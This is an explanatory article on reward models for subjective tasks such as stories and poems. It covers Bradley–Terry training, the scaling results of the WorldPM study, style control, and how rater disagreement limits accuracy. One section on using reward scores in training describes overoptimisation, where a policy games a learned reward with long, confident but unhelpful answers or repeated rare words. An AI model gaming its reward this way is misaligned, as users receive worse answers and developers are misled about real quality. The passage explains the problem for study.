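# Why subjective preference tasks resist scaling: reward models where no rule can score the answer

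## What is a reward model, and why do some tasks need one?

A reward model is a program, nearly always an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and a response and rates how good the response is, usually with a single number. To train one, developers have a person or another AI system pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, over many such pairs, and adjust the reward model until the picked response tends to get the higher score. They can then use the model's scores in place of the judge's choices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models are used to select training data, train other models and rank finished answers.

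Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made famous. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward behavior more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, but for some tasks it can come from another source.

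### A sum, a fact and a story

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20 to show how simple scoring can be. The policy writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box. A program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function for Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks, among other things, that the tenth value is 55. A score that a program computes this way is called a rule-based or verifiable reward. It requires only a procedure that tells right from wrong, not a unique right answer, since many different functions would pass the same tests.

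A factual question is a little harder to score. If the prompt asks who was president of the United States in 2006, a program can look for the name. But language models tend to answer in sentences, and one response that Lambert quotes adds that George W. Bush served two terms, from 20 January 2001 to 20 January 2009, which a simple string match can't fully check. A retrieval-based reward splits the response into separate claims, fetches relevant documents, and has a language model compare the claims with them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the truthfulness of an answer as the share of its claims that are true, so an answer with four claims and one wrong date would get 0.75. The same answer would fail under a stricter scheme, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as one of its baselines, because that scheme gives a binary reward that penalises any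 contradiction with the retrieved documents. In principle, the documents settle whether an answer is correct, but checking them takes a lot of computation, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that the standard methods, built for evaluation, are too slow to supply rewards during training.

Some prompts already have a good answer, such as an expert's solution to an exam question. A reference-based reward measures how well the response matches that answer. A language model usually does the comparison, because two correct answers may share few words.

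Now suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a goldfish. The program has nothing to compare the story with, and it can't look up whether the story is good. A famous story could serve as the reference, but a good new story need not resemble it. Poems pose the same problem. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed couplets about a fish with an ocean in her heart. The other based its poem on the fish's supposed three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. A reader may have a firm opinion about which poem is better, and good reasons for it, but there is no answer key.

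*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction between verifiable tasks, where a definitive ground truth can settle whether the output is correct, and non-verifiable tasks, where the criteria are matters such as aesthetics or creativity. For non-verifiable tasks, the reward has to come from human feedback, a learned preference model or a language model acting as judge. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge. Learned judges used to score nearly everything, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, observe that rules, retrieval and references can now supervise most of the objective qualities developers care about. This leaves the reward model indispensable mainly for matters of taste.

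### Learning a score from pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a judge preferred. Paid annotators supply some labels, and users supply others when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks them to choose. Language models can label pairs much more cheaply. Wang and colleagues took their pairs from public forums and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

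Lambert's reason for asking people to compare stories rather than write good ones is that they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the resulting label only shows which of two stories a person preferred, and both may be poor.

To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative, the expression simplifies to

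P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Say a reward model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A about 69 times in 100. Training compares this prediction with the label through the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

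loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the judge preferred A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the judge preferred B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. A model that gave both answers in every pair equal scores would always have a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2 (its closeness to the 0.69 probability is a coincidence). Any useful reward model must have a lower average loss than this.

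Training lowers the average loss across all pairs by raising the scores of preferred responses and lowering those of rejected ones. The size of each pair's update is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the outcome the judge did not choose. In the example, that probability is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 0.69 if the judge chose B, so an unexpected label moves the model more than twice as far as an expected one. This is true whether the unexpected label corrects the model or is an annotator's mistake.

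The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same prediction, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The formula also relies on assumptions about judges, several of which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists. Training on a strict choice doesn't allow for ties. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, although real people's preferences don't always follow this pattern. Wit, pace, accuracy and tact must also be combined into one number, which may lose a good deal of information about a story but loses little for arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong.

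A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which would predict the next word, is replaced by a small layer that outputs a score. This is called a scalar reward model, and it doesn't write out any reasoning. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after some analysis. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) attributes the growing popularity of generative reward models to their reasoning abilities and more detailed feedback.

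### Two uses of the score

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four stories score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy does not change, so the next prompt requires another N responses.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In one common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy again writes several responses to each prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The four stories above have an average score of 0.425 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the best story gets an adjusted score of roughly +1.4 and the worst roughly −1.2. The update then makes responses with positive adjusted scores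 more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Over many prompts, the policy becomes more likely to write a response that the reward model scores highly on its first attempt.

There is a catch, which is that the reward model is only an approximation of the people whose choices it learned from. A policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no one and rare words whose repetition happens to raise the score. When the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, the result is overoptimisation. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

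reward = score − β × drift.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the trainer takes a response the policy has just written and compares its log-probability under the policy with its log-probability under the starting model. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model receives a penalty of about 2.3 times β. The developer sets β to decide how much drift to accept for a better score.

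Lambert notes that many developers who train reasoning models on rule-based rewards have dropped this penalty, partly because a check on a final answer is much harder to exploit than a learned score. Stories have no final answer to check, so developers who train on them can't drop the penalty as safely.

### What "subjective" means

A task is subjective if competent judges can disagree about which response is better without either being wrong. Two careful readers of the goldfish poems, for example, might never agree. A task can be hard to check without being subjective, since a long historical answer may take a day to verify and still be plainly true or false. Disagreement caused by carelessness doesn't make a task subjective either. An annotator who prefers the wrong sum has made a mistake that more care would remove.

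Even on a subjective task, competent judges' opinions are more informative than others'. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that non-experts' choices cannot certify expert quality, so a reward model for serious writing is limited by the judgment of the people who labelled its pairs.

Subjectivity is also a matter of degree, and a single response can have both parts that are matters of taste and parts that are right or wrong. Lambert gives a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the next best alternative, as a case that needs a reward model, because the judge must weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness. But the judge must also weigh accuracy, and an explanation that gets the concept backwards is wrong. *Reward Engine* (2026) has a starker example, a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report's arrangement is a matter of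 taste, but the completion rate is wrong, and a model judge that rates the report as a whole can still pass it.

Some parts of creative work can be checked too. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) observes that writing prompts often contain many specific requirements. If a customer wants a story under 300 words, set in a lighthouse, with no dialogue, a program can count the words and a reader can confirm the rest. Those checks don't show whether the story is worth reading. Judges will often agree on that as well, since almost anyone would choose a competent story over a garbled one. Taste matters most when the two responses are close in quality.

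Researchers do not always use "subjective" this way. Wang and colleagues classify their tests partly by the source of the labels. They call a test objective if its queries have ground-truth answers, and subjective if its labels record the preferences of people or an AI judge. A user's vote between two answers to a coding question could then count as subjective, even if one of the programs does not run. A poor result on a "subjective" test therefore does not necessarily show that a reward model is bad at judging taste.

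### What it would mean to scale

Machine learning models usually improve as they get larger and train on more data. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the size of the model and of its training data, so each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, doubling the data would lower the loss by about 7%, and a tenfold increase would lower it by about 21%. The absolute gains shrink but continue, and developers can forecast them. A steady fall like this in test loss, the loss on examples held back from training, is a scaling trend.

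A reward model's test loss is the log loss above, computed on new preference pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, while test loss also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. If a model scores the rejected response 0.8 higher than the preferred one, the loss on that pair is 1.17. If the gap is 3, the loss is about 3.05, but either pair counts as one error when measuring accuracy. Test loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same if the model becomes more confident in its errors.

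Researchers can scale a reward model by training it on more preference pairs, or by starting from a larger language model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They can also use more computation for each judgment, for instance by letting a generative reward model reason at length before its verdict, or by collecting several verdicts and combining them. A scalar reward model has less room for this, because it reads the response once and outputs a number. If one of these methods fails, the others may still work. For example, a million more labels from hurried annotators might teach the model nothing new about stories, while using more computation on each story might still help.

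Wang and colleagues varied the number of training pairs and the size of the model, and found scaling trends on tests with well-defined answers but none on subjective ones. This seems surprising at first, because more data and larger models improve most of machine learning. A reward model is a language model that learns from examples like any other, and its training applies the same formula to pairs about stories as to pairs about sums.

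## Do reward models improve with more data and larger size?

To look for a scaling trend, researchers need far more preference pairs than they can afford to pay people to label. Forum votes are a plentiful, free alternative. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that a reward model trained first on forum votes needed fewer human labels afterwards, but they did not investigate whether ten times as many votes would help more. Wang and colleagues used forum votes to study that question in WorldPM (World Preference Modeling).

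### Fifteen million pairs of answers

Wang and colleagues make each pair by picking two random answers to the same post and comparing their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). An answer gets an extra vote if the person who asked the question accepted it. Most posts have only one answer, so they yield no pairs.

Some of the resulting pairs have a right answer. On a maths board, someone asks whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to themselves extends to a continuous function on the real numbers, and the answer with 16 votes gives a counterexample. Other pairs depend more on taste. On a board for freelancers, a beginner in web development asks where to find work. One answer, with 11 votes, warns against knowing only one part of the trade, and another, with 8, recommends building a portfolio of sample pages.

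The team first compared Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites dominated by programming and mathematics. They trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50. The last three rows are public collections that mix several kinds of task, and ArmoRM is an existing open reward model of similar size.

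| Test | StackExchange | StackExchange, maths board only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM (for reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Questions with known answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

Training on StackExchange pairs gave better results than training on pairs from either of the other two forums on every test. Surprisingly, pairs from its maths board alone worked just as well for predicting votes between chatbots. The vote gap within a pair also made little difference. Pairs one or two votes apart gave 63.1% accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes, and pairs at least 11 apart gave 62.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people on the same forum share preferences that hold across topics.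 But these results also suggest a problem, because accuracy on the chatbot votes stayed near 63% whichever StackExchange pairs the team chose.

For the main experiment, they collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs, or about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using the Bradley–Terry loss and showing each pair once. At intervals during training, they measured the loss on 12 test sets of pairs from other sources.

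### Where the loss fell and where it didn't

Three of the test sets were adversarial, with rejected answers that look good but contain a planted factual error, go off topic or leave something out. Loss on all three fell as a power law at every model size. This matters for overoptimisation because a policy in training can exploit a reward model that gives high scores to polished but wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weakness may come from too little training data.

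Another six sets were objective, with pairs about code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following explicit instructions. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7B model improved a little on short Python problems and on instruction following, but its loss rose on two harder sets, the coding test HumanEvalPack and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Only the 72B model improved steadily on all six. The authors call this emergence, meaning that an ability appears only above a certain model size.

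The remaining three sets were subjective, and each was labeled by different judges. The crowd votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then chooses A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The expert labels came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several trained annotators rated each response under written guidelines. For the last set, the helpfulness part of RMB, GPT-4 supplied most of the labels and people checked them.

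On all three, the loss soon levelled off or began to rise, and no model improved steadily with more data. Performance stopped improving at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the way through training. The 1.5B model's results differed clearly from those of the two larger models, but the 7B and 72B models had similar results. Careless voting can't be the only cause, because the curve was no better for trained annotators than for anonymous visitors.

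*WorldPM-72B*, the notes that accompany Qwen's released model, offers an explanation for flat loss on subjective tasks. A judge's verdict on such a task averages many qualities, and a reward model may get better at judging some of them while agreeing less with the judge on others. Suppose it gets better at noticing unclear explanations and also stops favouring long answers. If the judge likes both clarity and length, the two changes may cancel out, leaving the total loss flat even though the reward model has learned something useful.

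HelpSteer2 offers a partial check because its annotators scored five qualities separately. Scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise and fall together, while scores for complexity and verbosity follow the length of the response. WorldPM's loss on complexity and verbosity rose as training went on. So, measured against the annotators' scores, WorldPM got worse with scale on at least one component of subjective judgment, the one most closely tied to length.

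### Taking length and formatting out of the comparison

Length is easy to measure, so the paper tested how much of the plateau it explained, using a method from *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on its leaderboard and Claude so low, when many users' experience suggested otherwise. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each chatbot's strength from votes. Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting, so that if a chatbot wins votes by writing long answers, the advantage is attributed to length and not to the chatbot's strength. The ranking changed when LMSYS applied style control.

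Wang and colleagues adapted this to reward models. For each response they count the tokens and the number of lists, headers and bold passages. They then take the difference between the two responses on each feature and divide it by the sum. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other 200, the length difference is (600 − 200) / (600 + 200), or 0.5. After a normalisation step, they combine the style differences Z with the difference D between the reward model's two scores:

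R = αD + βZ.

β stands for four weights, one per feature. α and β are chosen to minimize the log loss on the test labels, and R replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula.

For example, suppose the reward model scores the 200-token answer 0.4 higher than the long one. That score alone gives the long answer a 40% chance of winning. If α and the weight for length are both 1, and the formatting is identical, R for the long answer is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 (leaving out the normalisation), and its chance rises to about 52%. If the judge chooses the long answer, the loss on this pair is 0.64 instead of 0.91, because the correction stops penalising the reward model for the judge's preference for length.

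Controlling for style made a large difference to the loss on the crowd votes and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with both training data and model size. With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on the GPT-4 labels, where it was still slightly behind. So larger size does seem to help on subjective tests, and differences in style had hidden some of the benefit.

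More data still did not help. The paper calls this an open question and suggests that forum preferences may conflict with the judges' in other ways. The expert labels make the style explanation look even weaker. Style control barely changed the HelpSteer2 results, so length and formatting can't explain the plateau there.

### How the reward model stopped relying on length

To see why style mattered more as training continued, Wang and colleagues measured how often the reward model chose the longer answer in StackExchange pairs held back from training. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. In a balanced set of 200 pairs, a model that picked the longer answer 130 times would have a phi of 0.3.

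Forum users slightly preferred longer answers, which is reasonable if authors who put in more effort write more. The reward models favored longer answers more strongly than users did, but this gap shrank with more data and larger models. The models' preference for heavy formatting, which was weaker to begin with, also declined.

Most of the models' later progress came from pairs where the preferred answer was the shorter one. Accuracy on these pairs began at 57% and rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the data. Where the preferred answer was the longer one, accuracy reached 82% very early and stayed there. Even the early models did better than a rule of always picking the longer answer, which would have scored 100% when the longer answer was preferred and 0% when the shorter one was.

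This is plainly an improvement by the standards of StackExchange. But a Chatbot Arena visitor who prefers long, richly formatted answers would choose differently, so the same change would then raise the test loss.

### Two AI judges and one series of reward models

Wang and colleagues also tested reward models by having them choose among responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt in two benchmarks. Each saved version of the reward model selected the response it scored highest, and an AI judge evaluated the selections. The selected responses became shorter on average as the reward models were trained on more data, and the 72B model selected shorter responses than the 7B model.

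The responses picked by the 72B WorldPM model scored highest on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, but on Arena-Hard they kept improving until 10 million. The instructions to the two judges probably explain much of this gap. AlpacaEval's judge is told to give a brief explanation and choose the best output from a human perspective, and its scores closely follow response length unless they are corrected for it. Arena-Hard's judge is told to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the two responses, and then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. WorldPM had learned to score concise answers higher, so its picks were more likely to match this judge's.

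That makes Arena-Hard a favorable test as well as a more careful one, so its late peak does not prove that the reward model kept getting better at judging subjective quality. For a similar reason, the early peak on AlpacaEval is weak evidence of decline. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The same caution applies to the GPT-4 labels in the subjective tests.

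### Benefits after further training

Wang and colleagues tested whether 15 million forum pairs had taught the reward model anything useful about subjective quality by comparing it with the original language model as a starting point for further training. They trained both on three conventional preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000).

Starting from WorldPM improved accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes in all six combinations of dataset and model size (7B and 72B). With style control, it raised the 72B model's accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7% when the model was trained on HelpSteer2, from 65.1% to 66.9% with UltraFeedback, and from 68.1% to 68.9% with RLHFlow. Accuracy on the GPT-4 labels also rose each time. The gains were smaller than on some objective tests, such as Python problems, where the model trained on HelpSteer2 went from 70.5%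 to 78.8%.

The forum pairs had plausibly taught the model to recognise qualities that people care about, but not how much weight chatbot users give each of them. A modest number of pairs from a more relevant source could then adjust that weighting. The WorldPM paper also compares versions of the model trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. More pairs generally gave a better starting point, but results on subjective tests fluctuated a good deal, while the objective average rose more consistently.

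The benefits also appeared in reinforcement learning. The team trained two 72B reward models on its own preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. With WorldPM, the policy's score on an in-house creative writing test rose from 73.52 to 78.07. The gain was larger than in mathematics (60.06 to 62.37) but smaller than in coding (56.63 to 64.51). Scores on the public AlpacaEval benchmark hardly differed, at 90.90 and 91.04.

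The creative writing result is encouraging, but it compares training on forum data with no forum training, so it doesn't show whether 15 million pairs worked better than 3 million. The in-house tests also follow Arena-Hard's method of using an AI judge, and human readers might have scored the stories differently.

### Weaknesses in the design

The flat curves are evidence about how well training on StackExchange votes transfers to predicting Chatbot Arena votes. StackExchange users vote mainly on answers to technical questions, while Arena visitors ask for anything they like and judge text that chatbots wrote. A reward model could therefore keep improving at predicting StackExchange votes without improving at predicting Arena votes. The experiment doesn't show whether the curves would also have been flat with 15 million pairs from people judging stories, or from Arena visitors themselves.

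To test cleaning the StackExchange data, Wang and colleagues used an existing Qwen reward model to find pairs where it disagreed with the forum vote, and trained a new model on those pairs alone. That model agreed with only 37% to 38% of Arena votes, so reversing its verdicts would have made it about as good as a model trained on the other pairs. Training on some forum votes evidently leads a model to prefer the opposite of what Arena visitors prefer. Still, removing such pairs from the StackExchange data raised accuracy on the Arena votes only from 62.8% to 63.5%. Wang and colleagues advise against removing them, since the votes may express real preferences that the existing reward model doesn't capture.

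The subjective tests also have problems. There are only three, none is devoted to fiction or poetry, and many Arena votes concern questions with right answers. In one pair, the prompt asks for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One response gives a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). The voter preferred the other response, which gives a false proof. WorldPM scored the correct answer 0.76 and the false proof −1.84, which counts as an error, with a loss of about 2.67, because it disagrees with the vote. In another pair, the voter chose a program that doesn't work over a longer one that does.

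Noise of this kind and honest disagreement between raters both limit how accurate any reward model can be, but WorldPM had not reached that limit. Further training on RLHFlow raised accuracy on the Arena votes, without style control, to 66.0% for the 7B model and 68.3% for the 72B model. The votes therefore contain a learnable pattern that the models had learned only in part from StackExchange pairs alone.

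Using test loss as the main measure creates a different problem, because loss can rise through overconfidence alone. A reward model that ranks 63% of pairs correctly, with a constant gap of 0.53 between its two scores, has an average loss of 0.66. If the gap grows to 2 while accuracy stays at 63%, the loss rises to 0.87, which is worse than the 0.693 for guessing.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, explain that Bradley–Terry training with weak labels can make the gaps between scores too large. They added a penalty for large scores and used their reward models to choose among several solutions to school maths problems. With the penalty, accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked early and eventually fell below that of choosing at random.

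Overconfidence may account for some of the rise in WorldPM's loss, but it probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. WorldPM fitted α when comparing results both with and without style control. A smaller α corrects uniform overconfidence by shrinking every gap in the same proportion, yet the loss still did not fall with more data.

Style control is also limited to length and three kinds of formatting. Wang and colleagues say they could not capture the influence of emotional and cultural preferences. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the Arena's method to the sentiment of a response, but cautions that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length raises the same problem. If longer answers tend to be more complete, a regression can't separate a voter's preference for the extra words from a preference for their content.

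### An untested conclusion

Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective tasks will depend more on better ways of collecting labels and better forms of preference model than on more pre-training data. They did not test this, since every main run used the same kind of label (forum votes) and the same kind of model (a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss).

One comparison in their results gives some support to the claim about labels. Without style control, a 7B model trained only on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs agreed with 62.1% of Arena votes, close to the 62.8% from training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs. But the two datasets differ in subject and kind of text as well as in how carefully they were labelled, and HelpSteer2's responses look much more like those in the Arena.

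The paper's recommendations are also in tension. It calls for better annotation strategies, but also for reducing the influence of small groups of annotators and having models learn from choices that people make naturally. StackExchange votes are already natural choices by a large community, and adding more of them did not help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) at least supports the warning about data volume, since pooling almost all the popular open preference datasets did not match a curated mixture.

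### Scaling with other kinds of preference data

If the main obstacle was the mismatch between StackExchange and the tests, a model trained on Arena votes should get better at predicting Arena votes as the data grows. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested them on 41,507 others. As expected, the loss fell with more data. It also fell with larger models, and the paper compares the pattern to the power laws of language modelling.

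However, their system reads only the prompt, not the responses, and estimates how well each of 130 chatbots would do on it. It might learn, for example, that users prefer OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-4o for arithmetic and GPT-4o to o1-mini for a suspenseful horror story. This is knowledge about people's preferences, including in creative writing, but knowing which chatbot usually writes the better horror story is very different from knowing which of two stories is better. Some of what the system learned may also be which chatbots have the style that visitors like. The result makes it hard to argue that crowd votes are too noisy for more data to help, but it doesn't show that a reward model that reads the responses would improve in the same way.

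In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a scaling trend on a task closer to judgment. They built about 720,000 pairs of research papers from the same field and period, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations as preferred. They then trained generative reward models to reason about the two titles and abstracts and predict which paper had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. It also rose with model size, from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.8% at 3 billion, 76.6% at 7 billion, 79.9% at 14 billion and 81.5% at 32 billion.

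It is debatable whether this task is subjective. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which paper is more important, but the number of citations is a fact, and it combines the decisions of many people over several years. The main test also used the same kind of label as the training data, unlike WorldPM's tests. The trained models did transfer to some other measures. On pairs labelled by reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 76.8% to 88.5%. The effect of size was less regular on these pairs, where the 14B model scored 85.4% and the 32B model scored 84.8%.

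Fan and colleagues trained reward models without any human preferences. They split web pages about mathematics in two and treated the true continuation of each passage as preferred to continuations from other passages. Accuracy on RewardBench and its harder successor rose steadily over 11 million tokens, a tiny amount of data for a language model. Increasing the number of passages the model compared at once from 16 to 32 raised the peak gain on maths from 10.7 to 16.1 points, but the gain on tasks outside maths and safety fell slightly, from 7.7 to 7.4. Those other tasks mostly involve factual accuracy and following instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the method could teach a model to judge a story.

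Studies that changed the form of the reward model have had mixed results. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (Dou, 2025) reports power-law scaling with compute and 85.5% accuracy on creative writing, compared with 57.9% for earlier models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that policies trained with larger judges were generally better. But in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models with 27 billion parameters did worse on subjective writing than versions with 7 billion.

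## How much of the plateau comes from people disagreeing?

WorldPM's loss on subjective tests stopped falling after about 3 million training pairs. People disagree about subjective questions, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Whether that limit explains this plateau depends on how much people disagree, and why.

### The best any model can do

Suppose 60% of people prefer poem A to poem B, and one person picked at random judges the pair. A reward model given only the poems does best by predicting A, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. In general, if a share q of raters prefers A, such a model's accuracy on the pair can't exceed the larger of q and 1 − q.

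The loss has a limit too. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average log loss over many raters is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p equals q, where it equals the entropy of q, a measure of how unpredictable the votes are. The table gives the limits for a pair that splits people 60/40, a pair that splits them 90/10, and a test set with equal numbers of both.

| Split | Highest accuracy | Lowest loss | How often two raters agree |
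|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 0.673 | 52% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 0.325 | 82% |
| Half of each | 75% | 0.499 | 67% |

On a 60/40 pair, even a perfect model barely improves on the loss of 0.693 that comes from guessing.

The last column is q² + (1 − q)², the chance that two random raters make the same choice. It is lower than the highest accuracy because either rater may belong to the minority, while a perfect model always picks the majority's favourite. A reward model can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

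Accuracy can also reach its limit before loss does. The lowest loss requires score gaps that reflect how divided people are, 0.41 on the 60/40 pairs and 2.20 on the 90/10 pairs. A model that gave the favourite a 75% chance in every pair of the mixed test set would have the highest possible accuracy but a loss of 0.562. More data could still lower the loss to 0.499 by helping the model distinguish the contentious pairs from the others.

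These limits apply when one rater supplies each test label, as in Chatbot Arena, and the model doesn't know who the rater is. If the label is the majority choice of a large panel, the poem with 60% support will nearly always win, and a good model could get almost every pair right.

### Three reasons for a split vote

A 60/40 split between two poems can come from random noise, as when raters misclick, get tired or answer differently for no particular reason. It can also come from stable differences between people, as when 60% of raters always choose rhymed verse and the rest always choose free verse. Or each rater may be torn between conflicting qualities, because poem A is funnier and poem B is better made.

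These causes can look identical on a graph of test loss, but researchers can tell them apart by collecting more information. If the cause is noise, people will contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again, and knowing who the rater is won't improve predictions. If people have stable differences, they will repeat their own choices, and knowing who the rater is will improve predictions. If qualities conflict, people will be least consistent on pairs that involve a trade-off, and will agree more when told which quality to judge.

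Noise can explain a flat curve, because a model with accurate probabilities approaches the lowest possible loss and stays there. Noise in the training labels slows learning but doesn't necessarily reverse it. If 90% of people prefer A to B and a random fifth of the labels are flipped, 74% of the recorded labels still favour A. The model still learns to rank A above B, but it underestimates how strongly people favour A.

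A rising curve needs another explanation, such as overconfidence or a systematic conflict between the preferences in the training data and those in the test data. Suppose 60% of forum users prefer the shorter of two answers, and 60% of chatbot users prefer the longer one. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693 on the chatbot users' votes. A model that has perfectly learned the forum users' preference has a loss of 0.754, so training has made it worse. The preferences can conflict because the two groups contain different kinds of people, or because the same people weigh length differently in the two settings.

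### What a single score learns from a mixed group

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the rater's instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by the average probability that raters prefer it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, so collecting more of the same data would not change the result.

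Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when it mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then gives an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But 80% of votes favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score the response without it 1.39 higher.

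Now suppose low-income students gain only 2 units. The average benefit of mentioning the grant becomes −0.4, so leaving it out is better, but every vote stays the same. Votes show which response each person prefers but not how much it matters, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They don't claim that average benefit is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

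The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but with three it may not. Say 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Story A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. Story B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although most readers prefer A to either of the others. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if C had not been in the training data, A would have scored highest, so the story the model scores highest depends partly on which weaker stories the data included. Scoring B above A also limits the model's accuracy on that pair to 40%, when 60% is possible.

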